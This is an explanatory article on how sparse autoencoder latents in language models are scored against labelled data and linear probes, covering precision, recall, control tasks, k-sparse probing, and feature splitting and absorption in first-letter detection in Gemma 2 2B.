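# Checking sparse autoencoder latents against labelled data and supervised probes

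## How a latent is compared with annotations and with a probe

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can describe. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation vector at that layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in much of the research, this vector has 2,304 entries.

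The individual entries are hard to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one unit in a small language model that fires on Korean text, on academic citations, on English dialogue and on web requests alike. Their hypothesis is that a network stores more concepts than it has units, so that each concept corresponds to a direction running across many units. The purpose of the autoencoder is to recover those directions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for autoencoders, write the standard design in two lines:

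$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D\,h + b_D$$

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation vector $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias, and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU function). The output $h$ has far more entries than $x$, often between 4,000 and a million, and each entry is the activation of one latent. For latent $i$ alone the encoder reads $h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$, where $e_i$ is row $i$ of $W_E$, the latent's encoder direction. A latent fires, in other words, when the activation vector points far enough along its encoder direction to overcome the bias. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector as a sum. Each active latent contributes its own column of $W_D$, its decoder direction, in proportion to its activation. Training minimises

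$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h\rVert_1 ,$$

where the first term measures the error of the reconstruction and the second pushes most latents to zero on any one input. The number of latents is the autoencoder's width, and the average number active on one input is its L0, typically between 20 and 200. Newer designs switch latents off by other rules than ReLU but keep the encoder and the decoder.

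No term in this loss refers to a concept, so a latent has no description when training ends. A person, or more often another language model, then reads the passages that activate the latent most strongly and writes a short description, such as "starts with S".

### What the strongest examples leave out

A latent's description is a claim about all inputs, but it is based on a small selection of passages. Suppose a latent fires on thirty requests for help with a crime and is described as "harmful requests". We can't tell from those thirty passages whether the latent stayed at zero on other harmful requests, because the selection included only passages on which it fired.

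Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, estimated, without using descriptions, how often this matters. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a latent fires, prompted it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the latent. Their main test used an autoencoder with a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations do not explain the failures, because human raters judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples.

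The six per cent figure covers only the latents that remained after Tian and colleagues removed those too rare to yield 15 examples in two million tokens and those that did not fire on shortened versions of their own examples. The removed latents made up 79% of the sample, and the share of insensitive latents among them is unknown.

The strongest examples can also mislead about the inputs on which a unit does fire. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. Among Quora questions, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages they began with a date, and in novels they described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Across four datasets, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Any one of these patterns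 would have looked well supported to someone who saw only one dataset.

### Firings against annotations

The most direct remedy is a dataset that records, for every input, whether the concept is present. The researcher first chooses a threshold above which the latent counts as firing. With ReLU the obvious choice is zero, though a higher cut-off excludes weak activations that may be noise. The rest is counting. Take 10,000 tokens, of which 400 are positive cases of some concept, and a latent that fires on 300 tokens, 270 of them correctly:

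| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Latent does not fire | 130 | 9,570 | 9,700 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of firings that are correct, and recall is the share of positive cases on which the latent fires. F1 is their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower of the two:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{270}{300}=0.90,\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{270}{400}=0.675,\qquad F_1=\frac{2\times 0.90\times 0.675}{0.90+0.675}\approx 0.77$$

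The Pearson correlation between firing and annotation, with each written as 0 or 1, is

$$r=\frac{270\times 9570-30\times 130}{\sqrt{300\times 9700\times 400\times 9600}}\approx 0.77 .$$

For a rare concept, the correlation is close to the geometric mean of precision and recall, so it is not much of a coincidence that it equals F1 to two decimals. Correlation can also be computed with the latent's actual activation instead of the 0 or 1, which takes the strength of the activation into account.

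This latent's accuracy, the share of all tokens it classifies correctly, is 98.4%. A classifier that always predicts "no" reaches 96%, because 96% of the tokens have nothing to detect. Nearly all of the latent's correct classifications are therefore on those tokens.

AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that a classifier scores a positive example above a negative one. Ties count as half, and a sparse latent produces many of them. In the example, the latent's activation is exactly zero on the 130 positives it misses and on 9,570 of the negatives. The AUC is about 0.84, regardless of how strongly the latent fires on the remaining examples.

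How common the concept is affects these measures very differently. The latent fires on 67.5% of positive tokens and 0.31% of negative ones (30 out of 9,600). If those two rates stay fixed and only the proportion of positive tokens changes, the measures change as follows.

| Share of tokens that are positive | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.995 | 0.675 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
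| 4% | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 0.4% | 0.46 | 0.675 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.84 |

On a balanced sample of 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, the latent fires correctly on 3,375 positives and wrongly on about 16 negatives, for a precision of 0.995. In text where the concept is ten times rarer than in the original example, more than half of the firings are wrong, even though the latent is unchanged. A precision figure is therefore close to meaningless without the share of positives in the sample, and a balanced benchmark will overstate the precision of a latent intended for use on ordinary text.

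*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95. Fewer than half of its raw activations were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles. The negatives in the original comparison were so numerous and varied that section titles had little effect on the score.

The kind of negative example matters as much as the number. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of the concept "is a politician". If the dataset contains only the names of politicians and other people, a unit that fires on all political content will pass the test. If the negatives are random tokens, a unit that fires on people in general will pass, since few random tokens name a person.

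Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 measures by deliberately damaging annotations that fit a unit well. In one test they deleted a random half of the positive annotations, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the other they added as many false positives as there were true positives, which imitates a description that is too broad. A usable measure should fall in both tests. F1, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve and intersection over union passed. (Intersection over union is the number of inputs where the unit fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. In the example above it is 270/430, or 0.63.) Accuracy failed both tests. AUC failed one, whether the unit's activation or the annotation served as the prediction. Rare concepts caused most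 of the failures.

Precision and recall can also each miss a poor description. Precision doesn't detect one that is too broad, and recall doesn't detect one that is too narrow. Suppose a unit fires on only the dogs and cats in a set of animal pictures, and on all of them. The description "animal" has perfect precision because every firing is on an animal, and "dog" has perfect recall because the unit fires on every dog. Of the descriptions "animal", "dog" and "pet", only "pet" has both. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names "precision" and "recall" because they treat the description as the predictor and the unit's firing as the outcome.

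Correlation no longer performed well when the sample was half the unit's strongest activations and half random inputs. This shortcut is common in automated scoring, and it distorts the mix of cases much as the balanced sample does.

If the measure is sound, precision and recall can indicate how a unit's concept differs from the annotated one. Gurnee and colleagues take high precision with low recall as a sign that the unit represents something narrower than the annotated concept, such as French nouns when the annotation covers all French text. High recall with low precision suggests that the unit represents a broader concept or responds to several unrelated ones.

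### A latent's direction against a probe's direction

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train, with annotations, on the full activation vector. It computes a weighted sum $w\cdot x + b$ and answers "yes" when the result is high enough. Logistic regression is the usual way to fit the weights. The vector $w$ is a direction in the same space as the latent's encoder and decoder directions, so the two can be compared without running any further text through the model. The measure is cosine similarity,

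$$\cos(w,e_i)=\frac{w\cdot e_i}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert e_i\rVert},$$

which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In 2,304 dimensions two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size, so even a modest value can stand out.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used this measure in *A is for Absorption* to find latents for the first letters of words. For each letter, they trained a probe and chose the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe. One latent, or at most a couple, had a clearly higher similarity than the rest.

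The choice between encoder and decoder depends on the question. The encoder direction and bias determine when a latent fires, while the decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction. The two directions can differ, most notably in feature absorption, where a general latent stays at zero on some examples of its concept because a more specific latent carries the concept there.

A high cosine doesn't guarantee that a latent and a probe agree, because it ignores the bias. Two classifiers with parallel directions can still disagree about thousands of tokens. A low cosine is also ambiguous, because when activations along two directions are strongly correlated across the data, a probe can use either one and make almost the same predictions. The cosine is therefore most useful for finding candidate latents, whose firings then have to be checked against the annotations.

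### k-sparse probing

In the remaining comparison, the researcher trains a new classifier on only $k$ of the latents. Gurnee and colleagues applied this method to the neurons of language models in 2023, testing more than 100 concepts in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and others soon applied it to latents. The researcher runs the annotated training texts through the model and the encoder, selects $k$ latents, fits a logistic regression on their activations, and measures its performance on held-out data.

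Selecting latents is the difficult step, because an autoencoder with 16,384 latents contains roughly $10^{19}$ different sets of five, too many to search exhaustively. Two shortcuts are common.

**Difference in means.** For each latent, compute its average activation on the positive examples and on the negative examples, and keep the $k$ latents with the largest gap. Kantamneni and colleagues give latent $i$ the score

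$$s_i = \left|\,\bar{h}_i^{+} - \bar{h}_i^{-}\,\right| ,$$

where $\bar{h}_i^{+}$ is its average activation over the positive training examples and $\bar{h}_i^{-}$ its average over the negative ones. Karvonen and colleagues also compare mean activations in this way, with $k$ set to 1, 2 and 5.

**Weights of a penalised probe.** One can select latents by training a logistic regression on all of them at once, with an L1 penalty that drives most weights to zero, and keeping the $k$ latents with the largest remaining weights. Chanin and colleagues do this for $k$ from 1 to 15.

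The shortcuts can select different latents. The difference in means scores each latent separately, so it may return five latents that all fire on the same tokens. The penalised probe is fitted to all the latents jointly and tends to drop duplicates, which improves the classifier but makes the list of latents less complete. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a search for the sparsest classifier can miss important units for this reason. Because the formula takes an absolute value, the selected latent may fire when the concept is absent.

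With $k=1$ the method tests a single latent, and the regression fits only one weight and one cut-off. The result can be somewhat better than counting firings, because the cut-off need not be zero. On first letters, Chanin and colleagues found that $k=1$ probing and the encoder cosine gave similar results.

Results for larger values of $k$ are harder to interpret. Suppose one unit detects "is an athlete" poorly but three units together detect it well. The concept may be spread over units that each respond to many other things, or it may be a union, with separate units for separate sports. Gurnee and colleagues could tell these two apart by checking which units fire together, because in a union only one fires for any given athlete. That check does not help with a concept like "living female soccer player", which a model could represent as the overlap of three units with clear meanings. Performance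 could jump from $k=1$ to $k=3$ in any of these cases.

For texts longer than one token, researchers must also choose which tokens' activations to use. Kantamneni and colleagues use only the last token's, whereas other studies average each latent's activations over the whole text. Averaging captures more of the text, but it can make a latent for French nouns look the same as one for all French words.

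### What a probe's success is evidence of

Latents are often compared with a linear probe. A high probe score on held-out data shows that a weighted sum of the activations separates the positive cases from the negative ones in that dataset. It does not show that the model's later layers use that sum, or that the probe has found the intended concept, since the probe could instead have learned any property that accompanies the concept in the training data.

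Showing that a model uses a unit requires an intervention, such as setting the unit's activation to zero. Gurnee and colleagues did this to neurons that respond to French text. The average loss on French sequences, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, rose by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. A unit can therefore detect a concept well but contribute very little to what the model does with it.

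A probe can also memorise answers. Many linguistic concepts depend heavily on the word itself, so a flexible enough probe can learn the answer for each word without using anything the model has computed about it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their main task was to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 categories, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could solve the task only by memorising the categories. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the main task minus its accuracy on the control task.

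A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have achieved nearly all of its accuracy by memorizing a label for each word. Subtracting control accuracy can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

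A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 weights, while a $k=1$ probe has one, so when the linear probe does better, some of its lead may come from memorising vocabulary. A simple precaution is to split the data so that no word occurs in both the training and the test set, because a memorised list of words then doesn't help on the test set. The latent in a $k=1$ probe is chosen as the best of many thousands, so it will sometimes match a concept by luck.

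*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the reasoning behind control tasks. Its method, which poses the question to the model as a prompt, reached 74.48% accuracy on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that the representation cannot encode random answers, so the probe must have learned them entirely by itself. The objection has some force, because the random answer depends on the word's identity, which activations do encode. Low selectivity therefore suggests that a probe may have memorised the answers, but does not prove it.

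Control tasks are still used, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as the solution to probes that succeed through capacity alone. Newer work designs the control around a specific suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with early states, so a probe could score well from position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

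### Earlier forms of the comparison

Scoring single units against annotations predates sparse autoencoders. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this for image classifiers in *Network Dissection*. They merged several existing datasets in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where objects, parts, materials, textures and other concepts appear. For each unit, they set a threshold that kept only the top 0.5% of its activations, then compared the resulting region with the annotated one. A unit counted as a detector if the intersection over union of the two regions exceeded 0.04. This cutoff is lenient, but the ranking of the networks stayed stable when they changed it.

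Network Dissection includes an experiment that shows why a unit and a probe can give different results for the same layer. Randomly rotating the layer's activation space preserves all the information in it and would leave a linear probe's accuracy unchanged, but it reduced the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit by 80%. Probe accuracy therefore cannot show whether any single unit corresponds to a concept.

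Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the method also depends on its list of concepts, because a unit with a clear meaning scores badly if the dataset has no annotation for it. According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), only about a quarter of the annotated concepts matched any unit, and a match doesn't show whether removing the unit would affect how the network handles the concept.

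Bricken and colleagues used rules instead of human annotators to check the latents of a language model. One latent seemed to fire on Arabic script, which a program can recognise from its character codes. They scored each token by how much more likely it was under Arabic script than in the training data. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. The latter share ranged from 25% for the weakest activations to 98% for activations above 5, so the description fits strong activations far better than weak ones. The correlation between the latent and the rule was 0.74. The latent sometimes failed to fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another latent for Arabic script was active in exactly those places.

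Bricken and colleagues compared a latent for DNA sequences with a rule in the same way and found a correlation of 0.8. Part of the disagreement arose because the rule missed sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing bases that the latent had detected. They chose these cases because the rules were easy to write. They gave a latent that responds to text about fantasy games as an example where a rule would be hard to write, and did not attempt one.

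## First letters of words: how single latents score against probes

A rule for identifying Arabic script or DNA can be inaccurate, so when a latent disagrees with the rule, it is sometimes unclear which is wrong. First letters avoid this problem because a program can read them from each token's spelling, which gives researchers the correct label for every token in the model's vocabulary. Chanin and colleagues based their 2024 study on this task because it let them measure recall as well as precision, without annotation errors causing mismatches.

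The task also requires knowledge that the model has to learn, because a language model receives each token as an entry number in a list, and nothing in that number indicates that "dog" begins with D. If the model had not learned spelling from its training text, a latent's failure to activate would be no evidence against the autoencoder. Chanin and colleagues therefore tested Gemma 2 2B with ten solved examples in each prompt. It named the first letter with high accuracy whatever the token's length, although its accuracy at spelling out whole tokens fell as the tokens got longer.

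### The prompt, the probes and the choice of latents

The dataset consists of the tokens made up only of English letters, in either case, with an optional space in front. Each token goes into a prompt built from this template:

`{token} has the first letter: {capital letter}`

A prompt contains a few completed lines, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unfinished one for the token under test, such as "dog". The model should continue with "D". Chanin and colleagues took the activation vector at the "dog" token, where the model first gathers information about the word. The model does not copy the letter to the end of the prompt, where it outputs its answer, until around layer 18.

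They trained a logistic-regression probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and tested both the probes and the latents on the other 20%. Each vocabulary entry is in only one of the two sets, which limits what a probe can gain by memorising. Memorising can still help, because "dog", "Dog" and "dog" with a leading space are separate tokens, and a simple split of the vocabulary can put one in the training set and another in the test set.

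The latents came from Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for the Gemma 2 models. Chanin and colleagues tested more than 200 of these autoencoders, with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and a wide range of L0 values. The autoencoders replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

For each letter, Chanin and colleagues chose the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe, giving 26 latents per autoencoder. A low score is unlikely to reflect a poor choice of latent, even though the latent most similar to the probe need not be the best classifier among 16,000. In layers 0 to 9, choosing latents with $k=1$ probes instead gave nearly identical average F1 scores, both by layer and by L0. Chanin and colleagues kept the cosine method because it is simpler and takes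 less computation.

### The gap between latents and probes

No autoencoder's latents matched the probes' F1, and scores varied widely between autoencoders. Latent 6510, in a layer 3 autoencoder with a width of 16,000 and an L0 of 59, is one of the more convincing latents. It appears to detect words that start with S and reaches an F1 of 0.81, but it does not activate on some ordinary S-words, including "short".

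The probe should score somewhat higher than the latent, since it is trained to identify first letters and the autoencoder's training never referred to letters. But the comparison rules out two of the usual explanations for a mismatch, because the annotations are correct and the probe's success shows that a linear classifier can recover the letter from the same activation vector. The fault must therefore lie in the latent or in its description.

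Precision and recall help to separate these two, and both depended heavily on L0. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in autoencoders with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in those with a high L0. A plausible reason is that L0 limits how many latents can be active on a token. If only about 20 can be active, a latent that fired on every S-word would take up one of those places each time, so training favours leaving some of these words to other latents. With 150 places, there is room for weak activations, including on tokens that begin with other letters.

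F1 does not show this difference. A latent with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.50 has an F1 of about 0.66, and so does a latent with the two figures reversed. The first fires on half of the S-words and on little else. The second fires on nearly all S-words, but half of its firings are on other words. Relying on the label "starts with S" would therefore lead to missed S-words with the first latent and false positives with the second.

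*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) replaced the language model with a program that builds activation vectors from 16,384 known directions, so the directions present in each vector were known. As in the spelling task, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. The best autoencoder design reached an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for logistic-regression probes. Each concept in this synthetic data is a single direction by construction, so a mismatch between human categories and the model's own cannot explain the gap. A shortage of latents may explain part of it, since the autoencoders had only 4,096 for the 16,384 directions. The shortage was deliberate, because a real language model probably has more concepts than any autoencoder trained on it has latents.

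### Why the curves do not give a best L0

The L0 that gives the best F1 varies by letter. When Chanin and colleagues plotted the letters separately, rare ones such as Z had their best F1 at the lowest L0, while others peaked at an L0 of around 30 to 50. They therefore caution against using the plots averaged over all letters to pick a single best L0. A setting that suits the average letter is a poor one for Z, and there is no reason to expect it to suit a concept unrelated to spelling.

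The best L0 also depends on what the latents are used for. In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that the model named. They set the latent for the true letter to zero and gave the latent for a randomly chosen letter its usual activation. This worked best at an L0 between 75 and 150, higher than the 30 to 50 that gave the best F1 for all but the rare letters. Even with the best autoencoders, in layers 7 to 9, the effect varied widely around the average, with some tokens changing completely and others not at all. In a broader set of tests, Karvonen and colleagues also found no single L0 that was best for every task, and they suggested 50 to 150 as a compromise.

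Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is nonetheless a correct L0, equal to the number of concepts active in the model at once, and that other values damage the latents. They trained autoencoders on artificial data with 50 known directions, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder recovered all the directions. At 18, many of its latents were still correct, but at 5, every latent had mixed in parts of other directions, depending on which ones tended to occur together. Training favours this mixing because it reduces reconstruction error. At an L0 of 5, the mixed latents had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder built by hand from the correct directions.

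If language models behave in the same way, the latents of an autoencoder with too low an L0 no longer correspond to single concepts, which is a problem beyond the trade of recall for precision. The 2025 paper concludes that most commonly used autoencoders have this problem. Its argument is still compatible with the earlier warning, because the correct L0 in this sense is a property of the whole set of latents, and twenty-six letters in one kind of prompt are too narrow a sample to find it. The paper instead estimates the correct L0 from how much the decoder directions overlap. For Gemma 2 2B, the estimate coincided with the best performance on a large collection of probing tasks.

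### Uppercase and lowercase L

Low recall can result from feature splitting rather than a defect in the latent. Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023 as a general latent in a narrow autoencoder being replaced by several more specific ones in a wider autoencoder. In a layer 0 autoencoder with a width of 16,000 and an L0 of 105, Chanin and colleagues found two latents aligned with the probe for L. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital "L", in passages containing words such as "LIFT".

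The strongest examples for latent 7112 include the "la" in the middle of a Slavic word and the "li" at the end of the name "Søli". Neither word starts with L, but the tokens do, and the annotations are also per token. "Starts with L" is therefore an inexact description of this latent, which responds to tokens rather than words, and only to lowercase ones.

To detect splits without reading examples, Chanin and colleagues used their k-sparse probes and counted a split whenever one more latent raised F1 by more than a threshold:

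$$F_1(k+1)-F_1(k) > 0.03 .$$

For L, adding a second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later addition raised it by less than 0.01. For N, no addition raised F1 by as much as 0.01. Chanin and colleagues chose the threshold for counting a split by judgement after inspecting cases like these, and they report that any value between 0.01 and 0.05 works well. By this measure, splits were more frequent in autoencoders with a lower L0.

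Some arithmetic shows what the rule can detect. Suppose that two latents divide a concept perfectly between them, with no false positives, and that the larger one covers a share $q$ of the positive cases. Its recall is $q$ and its precision is 1, so its F1 is $2q/(1+q)$. Adding the second latent brings F1 to 1, a gain of

$$1-\frac{2q}{1+q}=\frac{1-q}{1+q}.$$

A gain of 0.08 corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.85, and a gain of 0.03 to a $q$ of about 0.94. In this idealised case, the rule therefore finds a second latent only if it covers at least about 6% of the concept. A latent for the variants of a single word covers far less, so the rule excludes it. This is useful because such a latent may cause a gap in the general one without being a natural subdivision of "starts with S".

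The rule only identifies candidates. Someone still has to check what the added latent does, because F1 could also rise if the second latent fires on the first one's false positives and the probe gives it a negative weight. For L, the examples make this clear, because the two latents differ in an easily visible property.

After a split like this, the latent needs a new description, and a recount shows why it scores well. For example, a test set might have 1,000 tokens that start with L, 600 of them lowercase. The latent might fire on 570 of the lowercase tokens, none of the capitalised ones, and 10 tokens that start with other letters.

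| Annotated concept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with L, in either case | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Starts with a lowercase "l" | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The latent fires on the same tokens in both rows. Its score in the first row is mediocre only because the annotated concept is broader than the latent's. The label is easy to correct here, because the program that checks the first letter can also check its case. Unlike many explanations for a bad score, "lowercase" is also a short, general condition that predicts how the latent will behave on tokens nobody has examined. No comparable condition separates "short" from the S-words on which latent 6510 does fire, and a description that listed every exception would not predict whether the latent fires on a new word.

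*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) suggests that "is the letter L" might really be "is a capital L or a lowercase L", and includes artificial concepts of this either-or form in a test of benchmarks. This is an assumption behind the test, not a finding about Gemma. If it is right, the model represents the two cases separately, and the pair of latents reflects this better than the single probe does, even though the probe has the higher F1. The split is still a practical drawback for someone who needs to detect L in either case, because they have to find both latents.

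### How far one task reaches

The study's strongest conclusion is that latents that look like first-letter detectors can be considerably worse classifiers than a probe on the same activations, even when the labels are beyond dispute and the model can identify the letter correctly. One task is enough to show that this can happen, but it is a much weaker basis for estimating the size of the gap for other concepts. The 26 latents make up less than 0.2% of those in even the narrower autoencoders. Spelling is also unusual because the token alone determines the answer. A latent that recognises the word "short" can therefore always cover part of "starts with S", whereas no fixed list of words identifies a concept that depends on context, such as sarcasm.

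The scores also depend on the make-up of the dataset. Each token counts once, so an obscure word fragment affects recall as much as "said" does. The dataset has no digits, punctuation or other alphabets, so a latent that also fired on them would lose no precision. Its precision on ordinary text could be lower, or higher if its errors fall mainly on rare tokens.

All the F1 comparisons with probes come from Gemma 2 2B. Chanin and colleagues also trained autoencoders on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, but used them only to check that specific latents take over from general ones in those models. Model size may matter, since Karvonen and colleagues found that their tests based on annotated concepts, including first letters, gave substantially different patterns in the much smaller Pythia-160M. They attribute this to the model's weaker knowledge of things like spelling. If so, a low score would partly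 reflect the model rather than the autoencoder.

Researchers have nonetheless adopted the task widely. Karvonen and colleagues made it a standard part of SAEBench, with the same 80/20 split and the same threshold of 0.03. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a new autoencoder design, also uses the 0.03 threshold and counts a latent as representing a letter if its F1 exceeds 0.4. An F1 of 0.4 is a lenient requirement, since a latent with perfect precision could exceed it while missing almost three quarters of the tokens that start with the letter.

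## Why a first-letter latent misses words that the probe classifies

Latent 6510 does not fire on "short", although the probe can recover the word's first letter from the activation vector. Either the autoencoder's reconstruction loses the first-letter information, or another latent encodes it. Chanin and colleagues traced the information to latent 1085 in the same layer 3 autoencoder.

### What latent 1085 contributes

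Latent 1085 fires on variants of a single word, such as "short" and "SHORT". A reader of its strongest examples would describe it as a latent for that word and have no reason to mention spelling. But its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S. This is about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, which implies that the main latent's is around 0.6.

A strong activation can make up for this weak alignment. Chanin and colleagues report that latent 1085 fires on "short" with about five times the magnitude of latent 6510. Since latent 6510 is at zero on "short" itself, the comparison has to be with its activation on other S-words. If that activation is $a$ and decoder directions have length 1, the two latents contribute the following amounts along the probe direction:

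$$\text{6510 on a typical S-word: } a\times 0.6 = 0.6a,\qquad \text{1085 on "short": } 5a\times 0.12 = 0.6a .$$

Later layers thus receive about as much of the "starts with S" direction from "short" as from any other S-word.

To test whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set each latent to zero in turn at the token "short". They measured the change in the model's logit (raw score) for the letter S minus its average logit for the other 25 letters. They also added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back in, so that only the chosen latent changed. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5.

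Latent 1085 also identifies the word, so this result could also arise if later layers work out the first letter from the word's identity. Chanin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment after subtracting the probe direction from the latent's decoder direction. Zeroing the altered latent removes everything it contributes except the part along the probe direction, and this no longer had a significant effect. The model's answer therefore depended on the part along the probe direction, even though that part accounts for only 1.4% of the squared length of the decoder direction (the cosine between the two directions is 0.12).

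In this case of feature absorption, the description "starts with S" is correct for latent 6510's decoder but not for its encoder. The decoder direction points towards "starts with S", so the latent adds what its description claims when it fires, but the encoder does not activate it on "short". Absorption would also explain the uneven results when Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model output, because setting a latent to zero has no effect on a token where it is already zero.

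### Why training for sparsity produces the gap

An autoencoder could represent "short" with two active latents, one for the word and one for its first letter. It could also add the "starts with S" direction to the decoder of the "short" latent and leave the first-letter latent off for that word. Both options reconstruct the activation vector equally well, but the second uses only one active latent, so a sparsity penalty favours it. This works because "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues call such a pair of concepts hierarchical, with the general concept as the parent and the specific one as the child.

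Chanin and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with four known concepts. The concepts were perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, each with a magnitude of 1 when present. The first was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made the second concept occur only together with the first, still in 5% of inputs. The first latent now fired only when the first concept was present without the second, and the second latent's decoder direction became the sum of the two concepts. The autoencoder still recovered the other two concepts, which remained independent, so neither a shortage of latents nor a failure of training explains the change.

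A short proof shows why the loss favours this outcome. Let $f_1$ be the direction of the parent and $f_2$ that of the child, perpendicular and of length 1. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption in the encoder directions $e$ and the decoder directions $d$ of two latents:

$$e_1=f_1-\delta f_2,\quad e_2=f_2,\qquad d_1=f_1,\quad d_2=f_2+\delta f_1 .$$

If only the parent is present, the latents have activations of 1 and 0 and reconstruct $f_1$ exactly. If both are present, the activations are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

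$$(1-\delta)f_1+(f_2+\delta f_1)=f_1+f_2 ,$$

which is again exact for every value of $\delta$. The sparsity penalty does depend on $\delta$. If both concepts are present with probability $q$ and the parent alone with probability $r$, the expected sum of the activations is

$$q(2-\delta)+r .$$

This sum falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so the loss is lowest at full absorption. With the frequencies of the artificial data ($q=0.05$, $r=0.20$), the sum falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

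The proof allows the second decoder direction to grow longer as it absorbs the parent direction, but many autoencoders fix the length at 1. With the length fixed, the second latent must fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to give the same reconstruction, and the sum when both concepts are present becomes $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This sum still falls, from 2 at $\delta=0$ to about 1.41 at $\delta=1$, so the conclusion holds with a smaller saving. The proof compares only solutions of this form and does not show that training always reaches full absorption.

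In further experiments, absorption was often partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's magnitude vary, the parent's latent sometimes stayed weakly active to correct the reconstruction:

| Parent's magnitude | Child's magnitude | Activation of parent's latent | Activation of child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
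| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

Measured recall then depends on the threshold for counting a latent as firing. The second and third rows are correct detections at a threshold of zero but misses at 0.3, which a researcher might set to exclude noise.

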